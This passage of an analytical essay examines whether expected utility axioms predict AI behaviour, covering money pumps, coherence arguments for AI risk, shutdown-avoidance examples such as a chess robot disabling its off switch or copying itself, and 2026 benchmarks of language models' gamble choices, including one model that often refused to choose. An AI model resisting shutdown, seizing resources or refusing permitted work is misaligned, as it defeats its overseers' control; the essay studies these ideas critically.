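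A similar trick works against someone who makes the Allais choices. Suppose she holds Gamble 3, in which 11 tickets out of 100 pay $500,000, and pays the trader $100 to exchange it for Gamble 4, in which ten of those tickets pay $2,500,000. Somebody draws the ticket and announces only whether it is one of the 11. If it is not, she wins nothing and has lost $100. If it is, the trader offers her a certain $500,000 in exchange for her ten-in-eleven chance of $2,500,000 and another $100. If she likes certainty enough to accept, she ends up with $200 less than Gamble 3 would have paid. She can avoid this by foreseeing it and keeping Gamble 3, or by resolving in advance to hold on to Gamble 4. Defenders of expected utility theory say that a rational person would not stick to such a plan after the announcement. Mongin reports that Machina replied that not all the principles they relied on about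 sequences of choices were sound.

Gustafsson uses money pumps to argue that certain preferences are irrational, but this conclusion is disputed. *Money Pump with Foresight* describes another pump, which works even on people with foresight if the exploiter is persistent, and questions whether being exploitable must be a sign of irrationality. To predict behaviour from a money pump, we also need traders who know people's preferences, can reach those people, and take enough from them to make them change or leave the market.

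Some people would argue that because money pumps are rarely seen in use, people's preferences must roughly fit the axioms. Starmer is not persuaded, because Cubitt and Sugden (2001) proved in *On money pumps* that behaviour can violate all the standard consistency assumptions and still be invulnerable to money pumps. Such behaviour can even be what they call maximally opportunist, so people need not refuse to trade to avoid money pumps.

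The woman with the fruit can escape the money pump and keep her circular preferences if she never pays to get back something she has already given up. The trader gets 20p from her for the first two trades, and then she keeps the banana. On any new occasion she still takes an apple over a banana, a banana over an orange and an orange over an apple. Gustafsson would deny that this policy makes her rational, since he argues against resolutely sticking to a plan as a way to escape money pumps. But an economist predicting her behaviour has to allow for the policy whether or not it is rational.

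Cubitt and Sugden state two further conditions which, together with maximal opportunism, do imply that a person's choices follow an ordering and satisfy the sure-thing principle. Anyone who wants to infer the axioms from the absence of money pumps would have to show that people's behaviour meets those conditions too.

### Theories that economists did not pursue

Starmer thinks that economists have also let the appeal of the axioms stand in for evidence by rejecting descriptive theories whose predictions seemed irrational. The original version of prospect theory makes such predictions because it adds up the weighted values of a gamble's prizes. Suppose a 5 per cent chance has a weight of 0.13, a 10 per cent chance has a weight of 0.19, and the value of x dollars is x^0.88. The theory then gives a 5 per cent chance of $100 plus a 5 per cent chance of $99 a value of about 14.9, and a 10 per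 cent chance of $100 a value of only about 10.9, so it predicts that people will choose the worse gamble.

| Option | Calculation | Value |
|---|---|---|
| A: 10% chance of $100 | 0.19 × 57.5 | 10.9 |
| B: 5% chance of $100 and 5% chance of $99 | 0.13 × 57.5 + 0.13 × 57.0 | 14.9 |
| C: $18 for certain | 1 × 12.7 | 12.7 |

Prospect theory's formula ranks gamble B above gamble A, though A is the same gamble with one prize a dollar higher. In the theory, people first reject options that are plainly worse than others, so a person offered A and B still takes A. But she takes B over a third gamble, C, and C over A, so her preferences form a cycle.

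The economist John Quiggin, who developed an early version of rank-dependent utility, called this failure of transitivity an "undesirable result". That is a fair remark about how people should choose, but as an objection to a description it needs evidence that people do not choose this way, and Starmer says there was evidence that they do. Tversky had produced circular choices in the laboratory in 1969, and in 1999 Starmer found very strong evidence of the particular kind that prospect theory predicts. Economists have nevertheless kept to models with transitive preferences, and have put little effort into explaining why people choose dominated options or respond to wording.

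Starmer is not sure that this was bad for the subject, because scientists may need some fixed assumptions to make progress. The philosopher Imre Lakatos thought that every research programme has a "hard core" of such assumptions. But economists had reasons other than accuracy for dropping the alternatives, so the survival of theories with transitive preferences is weak evidence that people's preferences are transitive.

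### The supposed retreat to a norm

Savage presented expected utility theory as a prediction in 1948 and mainly as a norm in 1954. Jallais and colleagues write that he made this change after Allais tested him, and historians who describe a "normative turn" say much the same about other economists. Mongin checked this account against the proceedings of the Paris conference, which include the discussions as well as the papers.

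Early in the conference, Marschak distinguished the theory's descriptive use from its normative use and said that it was "too rigid" to describe behaviour, since a description would have to allow for some randomness in people's preferences. Samuelson called the theory "rather insignificant" as an explanation of how real men behave, and defended it only as a norm. Savage introduced his axioms as principles that nobody would want to violate deliberately, and claimed only that behaviour would sometimes agree with them. When Allais said that Savage freely conceded that the theory did not apply to real men, Savage did not object. Only Friedman kept trying to turn the discussion to "empirical generalizations", and the others said little in response.

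The proceedings do not mention Allais's example, which he showed to Savage in private. Other French participants did present counterexamples, so we can't rule out that the week's arguments hardened some positions. But Marschak had published his normative view before the conference, and Samuelson had already reached his through letters. In the spring of 1950 Samuelson wrote three papers attacking von Neumann and Morgenstern's axioms. *How Economists Came to Accept Expected Utility Theory* (Moscati 2016) reconstructs his correspondence with Savage, Friedman and Marschak from May to September of that year. Samuelson came out of it a supporter of the theory, but not of Friedman and Savage's account of gambling. According to *Samuelson & Expected Utility*, he said that Dostoyevsky had as much to teach about gambling as Pascal.

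Moscati finds that Savage too revised his reasons for supporting the theory during the correspondence, two years before the lunch with Allais. The sentence that won Samuelson over was about what "any sane preferer" would prefer, which is a standard and not a forecast. But the paper in which Savage and Friedman treated the appeal of the axioms as evidence about behaviour came out after the conference. Savage seems to have moved gradually towards the normative reading without ever completely giving up the descriptive one, which fits neither a sudden retreat nor a clean separation of the two.

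Even if every economist had retreated from the descriptive reading to the normative one, the norm might still be right. An economist goes wrong when he applies both readings to the same data. Suppose he tests 100 people, counts the 60 whose choices fit the theory as confirming it, and dismisses the other 40 as having made mistakes. He could reason the same way if only five people's choices had fit. Jallais and colleagues suggest that many economists in the 1950s may have dismissed Allais's evidence in this way.

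### Copying the merchants

Other arguments start from how some people choose and conclude that the rest of us should choose like them. Jallais and colleagues trace this pattern to Bernoulli, who supported his rule by saying that sensible merchants already followed it by instinct. In one of his examples, a merchant has goods worth 10,000 roubles at sea, on a route where 5 ships in 100 sink, and can insure them for 800 roubles. Uninsured, he would lose only 500 roubles on average. With logarithmic utility, he should still insure unless he owns more than about 5,000 roubles besides the goods.

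The Marquis de Condorcet, a French mathematician, objected in 1784 that this was not how sensible merchants chose. In his account, a merchant first requires near certainty that he will keep enough to support his family. He also wants a very high chance of not losing more than a given amount, and a fairly high chance of getting his money back with interest and something for his labour. Condorcet proposed to find the thresholds by studying people whose projects had succeeded, such as insurers who had stayed in business, but he never arrived at a precise rule. Allais likewise appealed to the choices of people whom everybody considers rational.

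The linking premise here is that we do best to imitate people who succeed at what we are trying to do. That is reasonable for someone learning to sail, but Jallais and colleagues raise two difficulties for choices under risk. First, deciding who counts as wise is already a normative question. Second, we have to show that the wise succeed because of their rule. If 1,000 merchants each stake everything on ten tosses of a fair coin, about one will win every time, and a young merchant who copies him will almost certainly be ruined.

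### Whether people have preferences to consult

In *Savage Revisited*, the statistician Shafer (1986) argued that Savage's case for expected utility as a norm relies on assumptions that experiments have refuted, in particular that people already have the preferences and probabilities that the theory organises. In Shafer's view, people construct these while they work on a problem. Most defenders of the norm think instead that facts about behaviour cannot count against it.

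Savage's own revision relied on the assumption that he had a settled preference between the gift of $500,000 and a good chance of the larger prize. He found one when he asked himself whether he would give up the gift for that chance. Another person might find no answer, or might find one answer when she thinks about the gift and the opposite one when she thinks about the larger prize. The sure-thing principle cannot determine which of the two she prefers.

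One reply is that a norm can apply to preferences that a person has not formed yet. Rules of arithmetic apply to a sum before anyone has worked it out, and a decision analyst helps a client to form consistent preferences without assuming that she already had them. This answers the charge that the norm is false. It doesn't fully answer Shafer, because a sum has one right answer, while the axioms allow many sets of preferences. If the client's utilities depend partly on the order of the analyst's questions, she has less reason to accept his recommendation than if he had found preferences she already had.

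Shafer concluded that an expected utility analysis is an argument by analogy that compares a person's decision to a gambler's in a pure game of chance. The comparison is close for a patient considering an operation that has succeeded in 99 per cent of a million similar cases, but remote for someone deciding whether to emigrate who can't list what might happen to her and doesn't know how she will feel about it. Another kind of argument may serve her better.

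Savage might have accepted much of this. *Making decisions in large worlds* stresses that he considered his theory valid only in a "small world", where people can always consider the consequences of a choice before making it. In a large world, some consequences cannot be considered until they arise. This restriction answers the objection that Savage's theory gives poor advice about emigrating, but it also brings him close to Shafer, since someone has to judge whether a real decision is enough like a small world. The axioms provide no way to judge this, and Binmore (2017) warns that working from axioms "closes the mind to factors that are not written into the formalism."

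Savage was also willing to let facts influence his choice of norm. In the 1960s he corresponded with critics about Daniel Ellsberg's finding that many people prefer bets with known odds to bets with unknown ones, a preference that violates the sure-thing principle. Zappia reports in *Leonard Savage, the Ellsberg Paradox and the Debate on Subjective Probabilities* that Savage defended his theory as a norm but would have carefully considered a more realistic set of axioms if the critics had produced one.

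### Testing the link

To check an argument that passes between roles, we can ask whether each premise treats the theory as a standard or as a model, and what supports the step from one to the other. The support is sometimes strong. For example, we can predict that an accountant will report the correct total of a column of figures, because accountants train in addition, check one total against another, and lose clients when they get it wrong. We can also test this prediction on a sample of accounts.

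Suppose an insurer argues that rational farmers would buy its rainfall policy, that farmers are rational, and that sales will therefore be high. The first premise is normative, but it also relies on facts about what farmers own and how much they dislike risk. The second premise could mean that farmers would accept the axioms if somebody explained them, in which case the insurer still needs something like P3. It could instead mean that farmers choose as the axioms require. The conclusion then follows, but showing that the axioms are reasonable cannot establish this claim about behaviour. The insurer would do better to offer the policy in one district for a season and count how many farmers buy it.

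## Whether AI risk arguments confuse the two roles

People who worry about advanced AI have to predict the behaviour of systems more capable than any that exist, so they cannot yet test their forecasts as an insurer can by counting the farmers who buy a policy. Some of them have used the axioms of expected utility theory to make these predictions. They call an agent coherent if its preferences satisfy the axioms, and they argue that very capable AI systems will be coherent and that coherent systems will be dangerous unless they are designed very carefully.

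### The argument from sure losses

The computer scientist Steve Omohundro (2008), in *The Basic AI Drives*, sketched the argument. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on the dangers of AI, developed its first half in essays for the reference website Arbital. Put together, their reasoning has five steps:

1. An agent that violates the axioms can end up with a sure loss, giving something up and getting nothing it values in return.
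2. A sufficiently capable AI system will avoid such losses.
3. It will therefore act as if it were maximising expected utility.
4. A system that maximises expected utility will, for almost any goal, try to gather resources and resist attempts to switch it off or change its goals.
5. Such a system is therefore dangerous by default.

Omohundro covered all five steps in a ten-minute talk in 2008, later published as *AGI-08 Talk* (2009). His example of a sure loss is someone who prefers Memphis to New York, New York to Chicago and Chicago to Memphis, and so drives in circles, wasting time and energy. His example of the danger is a chess-playing robot that will try to stop anyone from unplugging it, because it could then play no more chess. It will also try to copy itself onto other machines and steal resources, because these help it to play more chess.

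Yudkowsky's main essay, *Coherent decisions imply consistent utilities* (2017), stops at the third step. One of his examples involves no trader or other exploiter. Robert runs a hospital and wants to save as many lives as he can with a fixed budget. Suppose he pays $1,000,000 for a liver transplant that saves one child, and turns down a $100,000 dialysis machine that would save three people. By switching, he could save two more people and have $900,000 left over. Yudkowsky concludes that if Robert never wastes lives in this way, we can describe him as putting a consistent price on a life. If he accepts everything that costs less than $500,000 per life, rejects everything above $600,000, and has no options in between, prices of $510,000 and $590,000 describe him equally well. Yudkowsky stresses that Robert need not have any such number in his head.

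### From "should" to "will"

Yudkowsky recommends expected utility theory both for checking one's own decisions and for guessing how an advanced machine would look to us. A reader may suspect that he is repeating Friedman and Savage's argument that people probably obey the axioms because they find them appealing. Some passages by Omohundro raise the same suspicion. In the talk he proceeds "on the assumption that all AIs want to be rational", and in *Rational agents have universal drives* (2013) he describes what "a rational system" will do to maximise expected utility. If a rational system is by definition one that maximises expected utility, we learn nothing about any actual system until somebody shows that it is rational in this sense. *AI prediction case study 5* makes a similar criticism of the 2008 paper, that even if non-maximisers can be exploited, it does not directly follow that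 an AI system will become a maximiser.

But both writers also propose mechanisms that do not depend on the word "rational". Omohundro names three. Other agents take money from anyone with circular preferences, natural selection removes animals whose rivals can exploit them, and a system that can rewrite its own code can look for weaknesses in itself. He thought self-improvement would correct the most weaknesses, because competitors and evolution correct only those that others already exploit.

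Yudkowsky is more explicit in Arbital's *Sufficiently optimized agents appear coherent*. A system that has paid $150 for taxi rides from Berkeley to San Francisco to San Jose and back to Berkeley may notice that it has wasted the money. If it doesn't, its programmers may notice, or a training process that rewards good results may favour versions that stay at home. The behaviour can change without anyone regarding the rides as irrational, as long as the losses are plain and something corrects them.

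The best version of the argument links the axioms to machines' behaviour through a descriptive premise about training and self-correction, which could be true or false. This premise does for machines what P3 was supposed to do for people, and it does not depend on whether anyone finds the axioms appealing. The argument therefore does not assume that machines will follow the axioms because they should.

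The strength of the claim depends on which losses get corrected. The taxi passenger loses only because it has a stable preference for keeping its money, as Yudkowsky acknowledges. In the market experiments, people stopped asking too much for mugs after repeated auctions with quick results. A training process that grades thousands of similar episodes resembles those auctions, but it may teach a system little about situations that arise only once, such as a first chance to disable a safety control.

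Yudkowsky accepts that perfect coherence would need more computation than any system can have. He claims that people will not be able to predict any particular large violation by an advanced system, because the system will have enough computation to remove any violation simple enough for us to foresee. That is a good reason not to rely on such a system's inconsistencies, but it leaves open how closely the system fits the theory in choices too complicated for us to check.

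Katja Grace (2021) defended a weaker claim in AI Impacts' *Coherence arguments imply a force for goal-directed behavior*, that an agent with conflicting preferences does worse by its own standards than it could and so has a reason to change. The organisation's page *Agency* summarises the result as "probably a pressure to become more coherent, if you have preferences". *What do coherence arguments imply about the behavior of advanced AI?* allows for systems without preferences of the relevant kind, which would face no such pressure. Even an agent that does face it may not become more coherent.

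### What it costs to avoid every loss

The philosopher Adam Bales (2023), in *Will AI Avoid Exploitation?*, divides the argument into three premises: that violating any of the axioms exposes an agent to a sure loss, that AI systems at least as capable as people will avoid such losses, and that knowing they act as maximisers would help us predict their behaviour. He rejects all three but thinks a more modest argument might succeed.

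Bales's objection to the premise about sure losses concerns continuity. Suppose a system prefers A to B and B to C, but will not give up B for any lottery between A and C, however small the chance of C. Bales shows, with one further assumption, that it would pay a penny to remove a 10 per cent chance of C, and the same amount to remove a chance of 0.01 per cent or one in a billion. The system gets something for its penny each time, so it has not suffered a sure loss, though its behaviour looks odd. A system built to promote wellbeing might behave like this if it treated the suffering of infinitely many people as infinitely bad. Bales suggests that defenders of the argument could drop continuity, or keep it as a simplifying assumption.

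His case against the premise that capable systems will avoid sure losses begins with organisations. A company's directors can each have consistent preferences while the board's majority votes form a cycle. On a board of three, Alice and Bob might prefer plan X to plan Y, Bob and Carol prefer Y to Z, and Carol and Alice prefer Z to X. Many boards still decide by majority vote despite fierce competition between companies, so presumably either nobody exploits these cycles or the benefits of voting outweigh the losses.

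Bales thinks that a capable AI system would gain less than we might expect from satisfying every axiom. To exploit its violations through a series of trades, someone would have to know its preferences and control the goods it wants. Most real exploitation relies instead on threats, false information or superior knowledge of a market, and a perfect expected utility maximiser is vulnerable to all of these.

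He also describes three drawbacks. Developers who work to remove inconsistencies could have used the same effort to teach the system more about finance, which might protect its money better. Exact maximisation takes too much computation unless the system describes the world crudely. And a system that designs its own successor may have reason not to make it coherent. If the system prefers A to B, B to C and C to A, a successor with transitive preferences must lack at least one of these preferences. For example, a successor that prefers A to C will pay to get A instead of C, which is worse by its designer's preferences.

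Bales concludes that development will probably push AI systems towards maximising expected utility, especially in situations they often face and where others might exploit them, but may not bring them very close to it. His example of the boards suggests that this concession does little to weaken the risk argument. A board whose votes produce cyclic preferences may still buy up its competitors and fight off a hostile takeover. Similarly, an AI system could have inconsistent preferences about many things and still firmly prefer to stay switched on.

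### Gaps in a system's preferences

In the talk, Omohundro says the expected utility theorem shows that any agent that does not behave as a maximiser is open to exploitation. Arbital's *Coherence theorems* makes a similar claim about a whole class of theorems. It says that if we cannot view an agent's behaviour as fitting one consistent ranking, the agent must be following a dominated strategy, meaning that some other strategy would certainly have served it better.

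The philosopher Elliott Thornley collected statements of this kind in *There are no coherence theorems* (2023) and replied that no theorem shows that non-maximisers lose something. Von Neumann and Morgenstern's theorem, for instance, is not about losses. To show that non-maximisers do lose something, we need a separate money-pump argument for each axiom, with assumptions about how agents act in a series of choices.

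Yudkowsky concedes part of this in a footnote, where he calls his examples intuitive arguments that a theorem ought to exist. He refers readers to the statistician Abraham Wald's complete class theorem for a real proof. But Wald's theorem starts from a numerical measure of how bad each result is, so it assumes part of what the argument has to establish.

Thornley's main example is completeness, the axiom that Aumann could not see any reason to accept. Suppose a system has no preference between preserving an archive of photographs and preserving an archive of letters. It prefers the full set of photographs to a set with one missing, but it also has no preference between the set with one missing and the letters, so it is not exactly indifferent between the two archives. A trader who knows this offers to swap the system's photographs for the letters, and then the letters for the photographs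 with one missing. If the system accepts both offers, it ends up with something it likes less than what it had.

An agent with a gap in its preferences can avoid a sure loss, without closing the gap, by never choosing anything it likes less than an option it has already turned down. Having given up the full photographs, it refuses the damaged ones and keeps the letters. Gustafsson would object that a rational agent does not let its past choices bind it in this way. That may be right about how agents should choose, but Thornley needs only the descriptive claim that a capable system could follow the rule.

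Bales suspects that the argument for completeness succeeds for his purposes, because he asks only whether outsiders could model a system's behaviour as maximising expected utility, not how the system decides. A stronger reply is that a system would do better to fill the gaps in its preferences in advance. John Wentworth and David Lorell defended a version of this reply in 2023.

Suppose a system prefers one plan to another if and only if the first has higher average scores for both accuracy and speed. Tomorrow a coin toss will determine which of two changes the system can make. After heads, it can gain 10 points of accuracy by giving up 1 of speed. After tails, it can gain 10 points of speed by giving up 1 of accuracy. If it waits for the toss before deciding, it will not prefer making the available change to making none, so it may make none. But a plan to make whichever change comes up gains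 an average of 4.5 points on each measure, so today the system prefers that plan. If it commits itself to such plans, it will act as if it had a fixed rate of exchange between accuracy and speed.

The reply shows that gaps can leave a system worse off, and it adds to the pressure that Grace describes. But it applies only to choices that a system can foresee and make commitments about, so it doesn't show that capable systems will have no gaps.

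### From "as if" to a goal

To say that a system acts as if it maximises expected utility is to describe a pattern in its choices. Omohundro's robot also has a goal, plans how to achieve it and defends itself against people who get in the way. Rohin Shah's *Coherence arguments do not imply goal-directed behavior* (2018) argues that the pattern does not imply the goal. If we may redescribe outcomes freely, every behaviour fits some utility function, even a robot's constant twitching.

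The danger therefore depends on the system's utility function. Suppose a chess-playing system expects to win 1,000 more games if it keeps running, but there is a 10 per cent chance that its operators will switch it off for good tonight. It could disable the switch, but it would have to abandon the game in progress and lose the time it needs to win 20 games.

| What has utility for the system | Leaves the switch alone | Disables the switch |
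|---|---|---|
| 1 for every game it ever wins | 900 | 980 |
| 1 for winning the game in progress, which it has an 80% chance of doing | 0.8 | 0 |
| 1 for following a written list of movements, which does not include touching the switch | 1 | 0 |

All three systems satisfy the axioms, but only the one that counts every win has a reason to disable the switch. Omohundro's fourth step is sound for systems like that one. To apply it to AI in general, we need evidence that training or design will produce such systems.

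Some critics make the point by imagining a universe without chance, in which an AI system can foresee everything. All its options would have certain outcomes, so the axioms would require little more than a transitive ranking. Few people would argue that transitivity leads to catastrophe, yet a system that foresaw everything would surely be no safer than one that had to guess.

Richard Ngo, another AI researcher, objected in 2019 that von Neumann and Morgenstern's axioms apply to preferences among hypothetical options at a single moment, but we would judge an AI system by what it does over time. If an agent's preferences are about states of the world at an instant, it will look incoherent for no good reason when it cares about keeping a promise or about how a result came about, but if they are about whole histories, nothing it does can be incoherent. Ngo later wrote that the argument lacks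 an adequate account of goal-directedness, and that further evidence for coherence would not supply one.

One reply restricts which utility functions count. *Comment on Coherence arguments do not imply goal directed behavior* accepts that Shah's argument is sound but says it misses an important connection between coherence and goals. The lengths of the functions in the table can support this reply. The function for the twitching robot is as long as the record of its twitches, so it compresses nothing, while "1 for every game won" is short and predicts many moves. When a short function fits a long record of varied behaviour, we have good reason to say that the system pursues a goal.

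Bales suggests one could argue that AI systems will have fairly simple utility functions, perhaps because these need less computation. But simplicity does not guarantee danger, since a function that assigns 1 for winning the game in progress is nearly as simple as one that assigns 1 for every game won. Bales mentions a separate argument that AI systems are likely to have utility functions with a broad scope. His example is the function that counts every win, which places no limit on where, when or how often the system should win.

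Another reply restricts utility to outcomes and appeals to training. Developers commonly reward a system for its results, and training that grades results will penalise a system that goes round in circles, even if that behaviour maximises some utility function over histories. This is the most persuasive reply, and defenders were still using it against Shah as recently as 2026, but it is compatible with what he argued. It depends on the premises that training makes a system care mainly about later results and that a capable system of that kind will seek resources and protect itself. Both are claims about how machines learn and plan, and neither follows from the axioms.

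The "as if" reading also raises a problem about evidence. Friedman thought that a hypothesis includes a statement of where it works. The moves of a strong chess program fit the function "win this game" extremely well, but we cannot infer that the program would defend its power supply, because none of its moves affects the power supply. A system that can run commands on other computers may be able to defend itself. We still could not infer from its chess record whether it would, because functions that rank every chess move the same way can rank defending the power supply differently.

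One of Omohundro's claims requires a system to have an explicit utility function, not just to act as if it had one. He expected systems to write down their utility functions and guard them against change, since a system that loves books would work against its current goals if it came to value burning them. But a system can resist a change of goals without a stored formula, just as a person can refuse a drug that would make him stop loving his children.

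### Two senses of intelligence

Arguments about AI risk may also shift between two meanings of "intelligent". In *Existential risk from AI and orthogonality* (2022), the philosophers Vincent Müller and Michael Cannon examine two claims that often appear together in these arguments. One is that AI systems will become more intelligent than people and escape our control. The other, known as the orthogonality thesis, is that almost any level of intelligence can be combined with almost any goal, even a trivial one such as making as many paperclips as possible.

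Müller and Cannon argue that the claim about AI escaping our control uses a general sense of intelligence, the kind in which people surpass other animals. This includes the ability to ask whether one's goals are worth pursuing. They find the orthogonality thesis plausible only in an instrumental sense of intelligence, meaning skill at finding means to given ends. If both claims use the general sense, a superintelligent system might reconsider a goal such as making paperclips. If both use the instrumental sense, Müller and Cannon see no guarantee that the system will surpass us in the way the argument needs.

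The philosopher Nick Bostrom, who named the orthogonality thesis, said in 2012 that by "intelligence" he meant roughly the capacity for instrumental reasoning. A defender of the risk argument can keep that definition and argue that this kind of intelligence is dangerous enough, because breaking into computers, raising money and deceiving people all depend on finding means to an end. She can also accept that a system will be able to reflect on its goals but deny that reflection will change them, just as a heavy smoker can understand every argument against smoking without wanting to stop.

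That reply seems right, but the defender still has to show that skill at choosing means could, by itself, defeat people who combine it with judgement about what is worth doing. Expected utility theory cannot settle this for either side, because "rational" in the theory's sense describes how preferences fit together, not whether they are worth having.

### Risk arguments that do without the theory

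In 2016 Yudkowsky asked the economist Bryan Caplan which of several statements about unfriendly AI he denied, and Caplan (2016) answered point by point. The list opens with the orthogonality thesis and with instrumental convergence, the claim that systems with very different goals will seek the same means. A system that makes paperclips could harm people without hating them, because it can use the atoms in their bodies. The axioms appear in neither statement. Caplan agreed that AI systems are not automatically nice and found much of the rest too full of jargon to judge.

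Instrumental convergence requires only that a system want something in the world, plan ahead, and choose effective means fairly reliably. People who make the Allais choices do all three, and most of them want money and avoid death. *Contra “Strong Coherence”* argues that many AI risk scenarios assume more coherence than any human or animal has, and more than current training methods seem likely to produce. If so, those scenarios need revising, but the lack of coherence is only slightly reassuring, because humans have driven many species to extinction without satisfying the independence axiom.

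Bales thinks it would go too far to drop the formal model and study only which goals AI systems are likely to have. He recommends using expected utility theory alongside game theory and looser ideas of goal-directedness, treating each as a partial model. Arguments about people misusing AI, or about its effects on employment, don't depend on a theory of how the systems choose.

### The theory as a design target

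Engineers can also use expected utility theory as a specification for what they build. In *Artificial Intelligence and the Economics of Decision-Making*, Naudé (2023) says that anyone who wants to create autonomous agents that decide rationally faces two questions: which decision theory to use and how to implement it. *The Future Economics of Artificial Intelligence* (2022) describes expected utility maximisation as a perspective that economics and AI research share.

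Engineers' beliefs give the argument another way to move from how agents should choose to how AI systems will behave. If engineers believe that a rational agent should maximise expected utility, and they succeed in building one, it will maximise expected utility. This inference is sound, but the danger then comes from a design decision that the engineers could make differently.

Tan Zhi-Xuan and three co-authors argue in *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (2024) that AI designers should aim for something other than expected utility maximisation. They use objections to the theory's axioms to deny that rational agents must maximise expected utility, so a system designed with another target is not defective for that reason. They add that the theory places no limits on which preferences are acceptable, and that human preferences leave out much of what people value. They propose that an AI system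 should instead meet standards suited to its social role, such as that of an assistant, and that the people it affects should negotiate those standards.

An assistant helping a family settle an estate, for example, would have duties of confidentiality and fairness beyond satisfying whichever relative is typing. A defender of expected utility could answer that the assistant must still weigh those duties against one another, and that any consistent way of doing so will fit some utility function. Shah's reasoning supports this answer, but a function fitted afterwards does not help the designer decide which duties to include.

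In *Shutdownable Agents through POST-Agency* (2025), Thornley proposes a different target that deliberately uses gaps in preferences. He suggests training systems to have preferences only between histories of the same length. A chess system trained this way would prefer winning more games before a given shutdown date, but it would have no preference between an early shutdown and a late one.

Under his further conditions, the system ignores how its actions affect the chance of each shutdown date and compares its options separately for each date. If the operators would switch it off tonight, disabling the switch makes it forfeit the game in progress. If they would let it run on, disabling the switch reduces its wins from 1,000 to 980. It does worse in both cases, so it leaves the switch alone. The ordinary maximiser in the table counts the same wins but disables the switch.

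Yudkowsky writes in his Arbital essay that builders could make an incoherent system if safety required it, but that this would be difficult because they would have to resist the pressures of training and any pressure the system put on itself or on other systems it created. Designers following Thornley's proposal would therefore need to check after each round of training that the system had not acquired a preference about when it is switched off.

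## How far the choices of AI systems fit the theory

Researchers can now use large language models to test whether training pushes AI systems towards the axioms. Developers train these models to predict the next word in an enormous body of text, and then to answer questions and carry out tasks.

If a language model maximises expected utility, its choices should never form a cycle. The value it gives a lottery should equal the probability-weighted average of the values it gives the outcomes. Rewording a question without changing its content should not change the model's answer. A utility function fitted to some of its choices should predict others.

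If a model passed all these tests, that would support the "as if" reading but not explain why it passed. The model might contain a representation of how good each outcome is that steers its choices, which would bring it closest to the systems Omohundro described. Or it might have learned from textbooks how a rational person is supposed to answer, and answer that way whenever a question looks like an exercise. That habit might disappear when the question no longer resembles a textbook exercise.

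### A coin toss for twenty tokens

In *Benchmarking AI risk behaviors*, Mikaelson, Adragna and colleagues (2026) offered several leading models of 2026 a choice between a 50 per cent chance of 20 tokens and a sure amount ranging from 5 to 15 tokens. They put each choice to each model 50 times and estimated the sure amount that the model treated as equal to the gamble. Then they varied details that should make no difference. The table shows how much that amount varied, in tokens.

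| Model | Repeating the same prompt | Rewriting the prompt | Swapping the order of the options | Presenting the amounts together or separately |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 0.312 | 0.860 | 0.950 | 1.459 |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 0.002 | 0.004 | 0 | 0 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0.030 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Grok 4.6 | 0.034 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

(The first column is a standard deviation and the others are largest differences. The figures for rewriting leave out the most variable fifth of the 37 versions.)

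Three of the four models hardly varied. One sentence in the paper calls Opus 5 the most stable, but the numbers measure spread, so they show it was the least stable.

OpenAI's newer models also value the gamble closer to its average payoff of 10 tokens. GPT-4.1 treated it as worth 7.57 tokens, GPT-5.1 as worth 9.29 and GPT-5.6 as worth 9.49. The last figure is probably as close to 10 as the method allows, since a model that prefers 10 sure tokens to the gamble, and the gamble to 9, switches between those two amounts. Mikaelson and colleagues conclude that newer models are steadier because they more often choose by average payoff.

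A model's answers can move closer to average payoffs without fitting expected utility theory any better. GPT-4.1's answer fits the utility function u(x) = x^0.71, but any answer between 0 and 20 tokens would fit some curve, so only the consistency of the answers counts in favour of the theory. Opus 5 was more cautious than the others and its caution varied more with the subject, which the axioms allow. However, presenting the amounts together moved its answer by 1.459 tokens, which violates the axioms.

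Choices between a coin toss and a sure amount also cannot show whether a model would make the Allais choices, because the probability never changes. A model that always chose the higher average payoff would not make them, but Mikaelson and colleagues tested only even chances, and they note that small chances of extreme results may matter most for safety. Even a model that made the Allais choices might not violate the independence axiom. *Sensitivity to Subjective Expected Utility Maximization* (2026) notes that Isaac Levi accounted for these choices in 1986 by giving up the completeness axiom instead.

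Another study, *The psychophysics of affect in large language models* (2026), reports how often models from late 2025 and early 2026, and some older ones, choose according to the average payoff.

| Models | Took the gamble when it paid more on average | Took the gamble when it paid less on average |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 nano, GPT-5.2, Grok 4.3, Gemini 3 Flash, Kimi K2.5 | 94.3–99.9% | 0.2–10.0% |
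| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 83.5% | 10.8% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 73.0% | 21.2% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 31.9% | 22.8% |

When the gamble and the sure option had the same average payoff, most models took the sure option. That could come from a slightly concave utility curve, or from a habit of breaking ties in favour of certainty.

These results support the "as if" reading for simple gambles, but they give little support to the idea that the models want the prizes. Mikaelson and colleagues report that GPT-5.6 Sol, among others, treated each problem as a set of numbers and was surprisingly insensitive to which goods were at stake, and even to legal constraints. A system that wanted computing power would hardly treat it the same way as play money. A simpler explanation is that the models learned the arithmetic from worked examples. Larger models would not inevitably learn to choose this way, though, since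 Opus 5 is an exception and its successor, Opus 5.5, was so cautious that it very often refused to choose.

### Lives saved and lives lost

In 2024 two teams found that language models were about as sensitive as people to whether a problem described gains or losses. According to *CogBias* (2026), models trained to follow instructions were sometimes more sensitive. Later work suggests that this depends on whether a model reasons before it answers.

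*Information Access and Gain-Loss Framing in Six Large Language Models* (2026) tested models that answer directly and found that they chose a safe option more often when it was described as lives saved than as lives lost. Letting the models open up to four of seven cards with more information about the options narrowed the gap between the two descriptions in most models. In a balanced comparison, however, the gap fell within 10 percentage points in only 2 of 18 cases, and two models kept gaps of between 28 and 66 points. The paper left out reasoning models, which write out intermediate steps before answering, because Ge and colleagues had found them largely insensitive to this framing.

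Reasoning would plausibly help, because a model that writes out what one description implies can compare it with the other. But Tversky and Kahneman's disease problem is among the most famous in psychology, and a model may have read many explanations of the correct answer. A new problem with the same structure would better test whether a model has learned to compare descriptions.

Framing effects can be much larger in less familiar problems. *Framing Effects in Independent-Agent Large Language Models* (2026) gave 82 models two versions of a voting problem in which an individual's interest conflicts with the group's. The models chose option B 4.3 per cent of the time in one version and 68.8 per cent in the other. The paper treats the versions as logically equivalent, but the result of a vote depends on what others do, so a model could change its answer without violating any axiom if the cooperative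 wording led it to expect more cooperation. The disease problem avoids this difficulty because it states all the probabilities.

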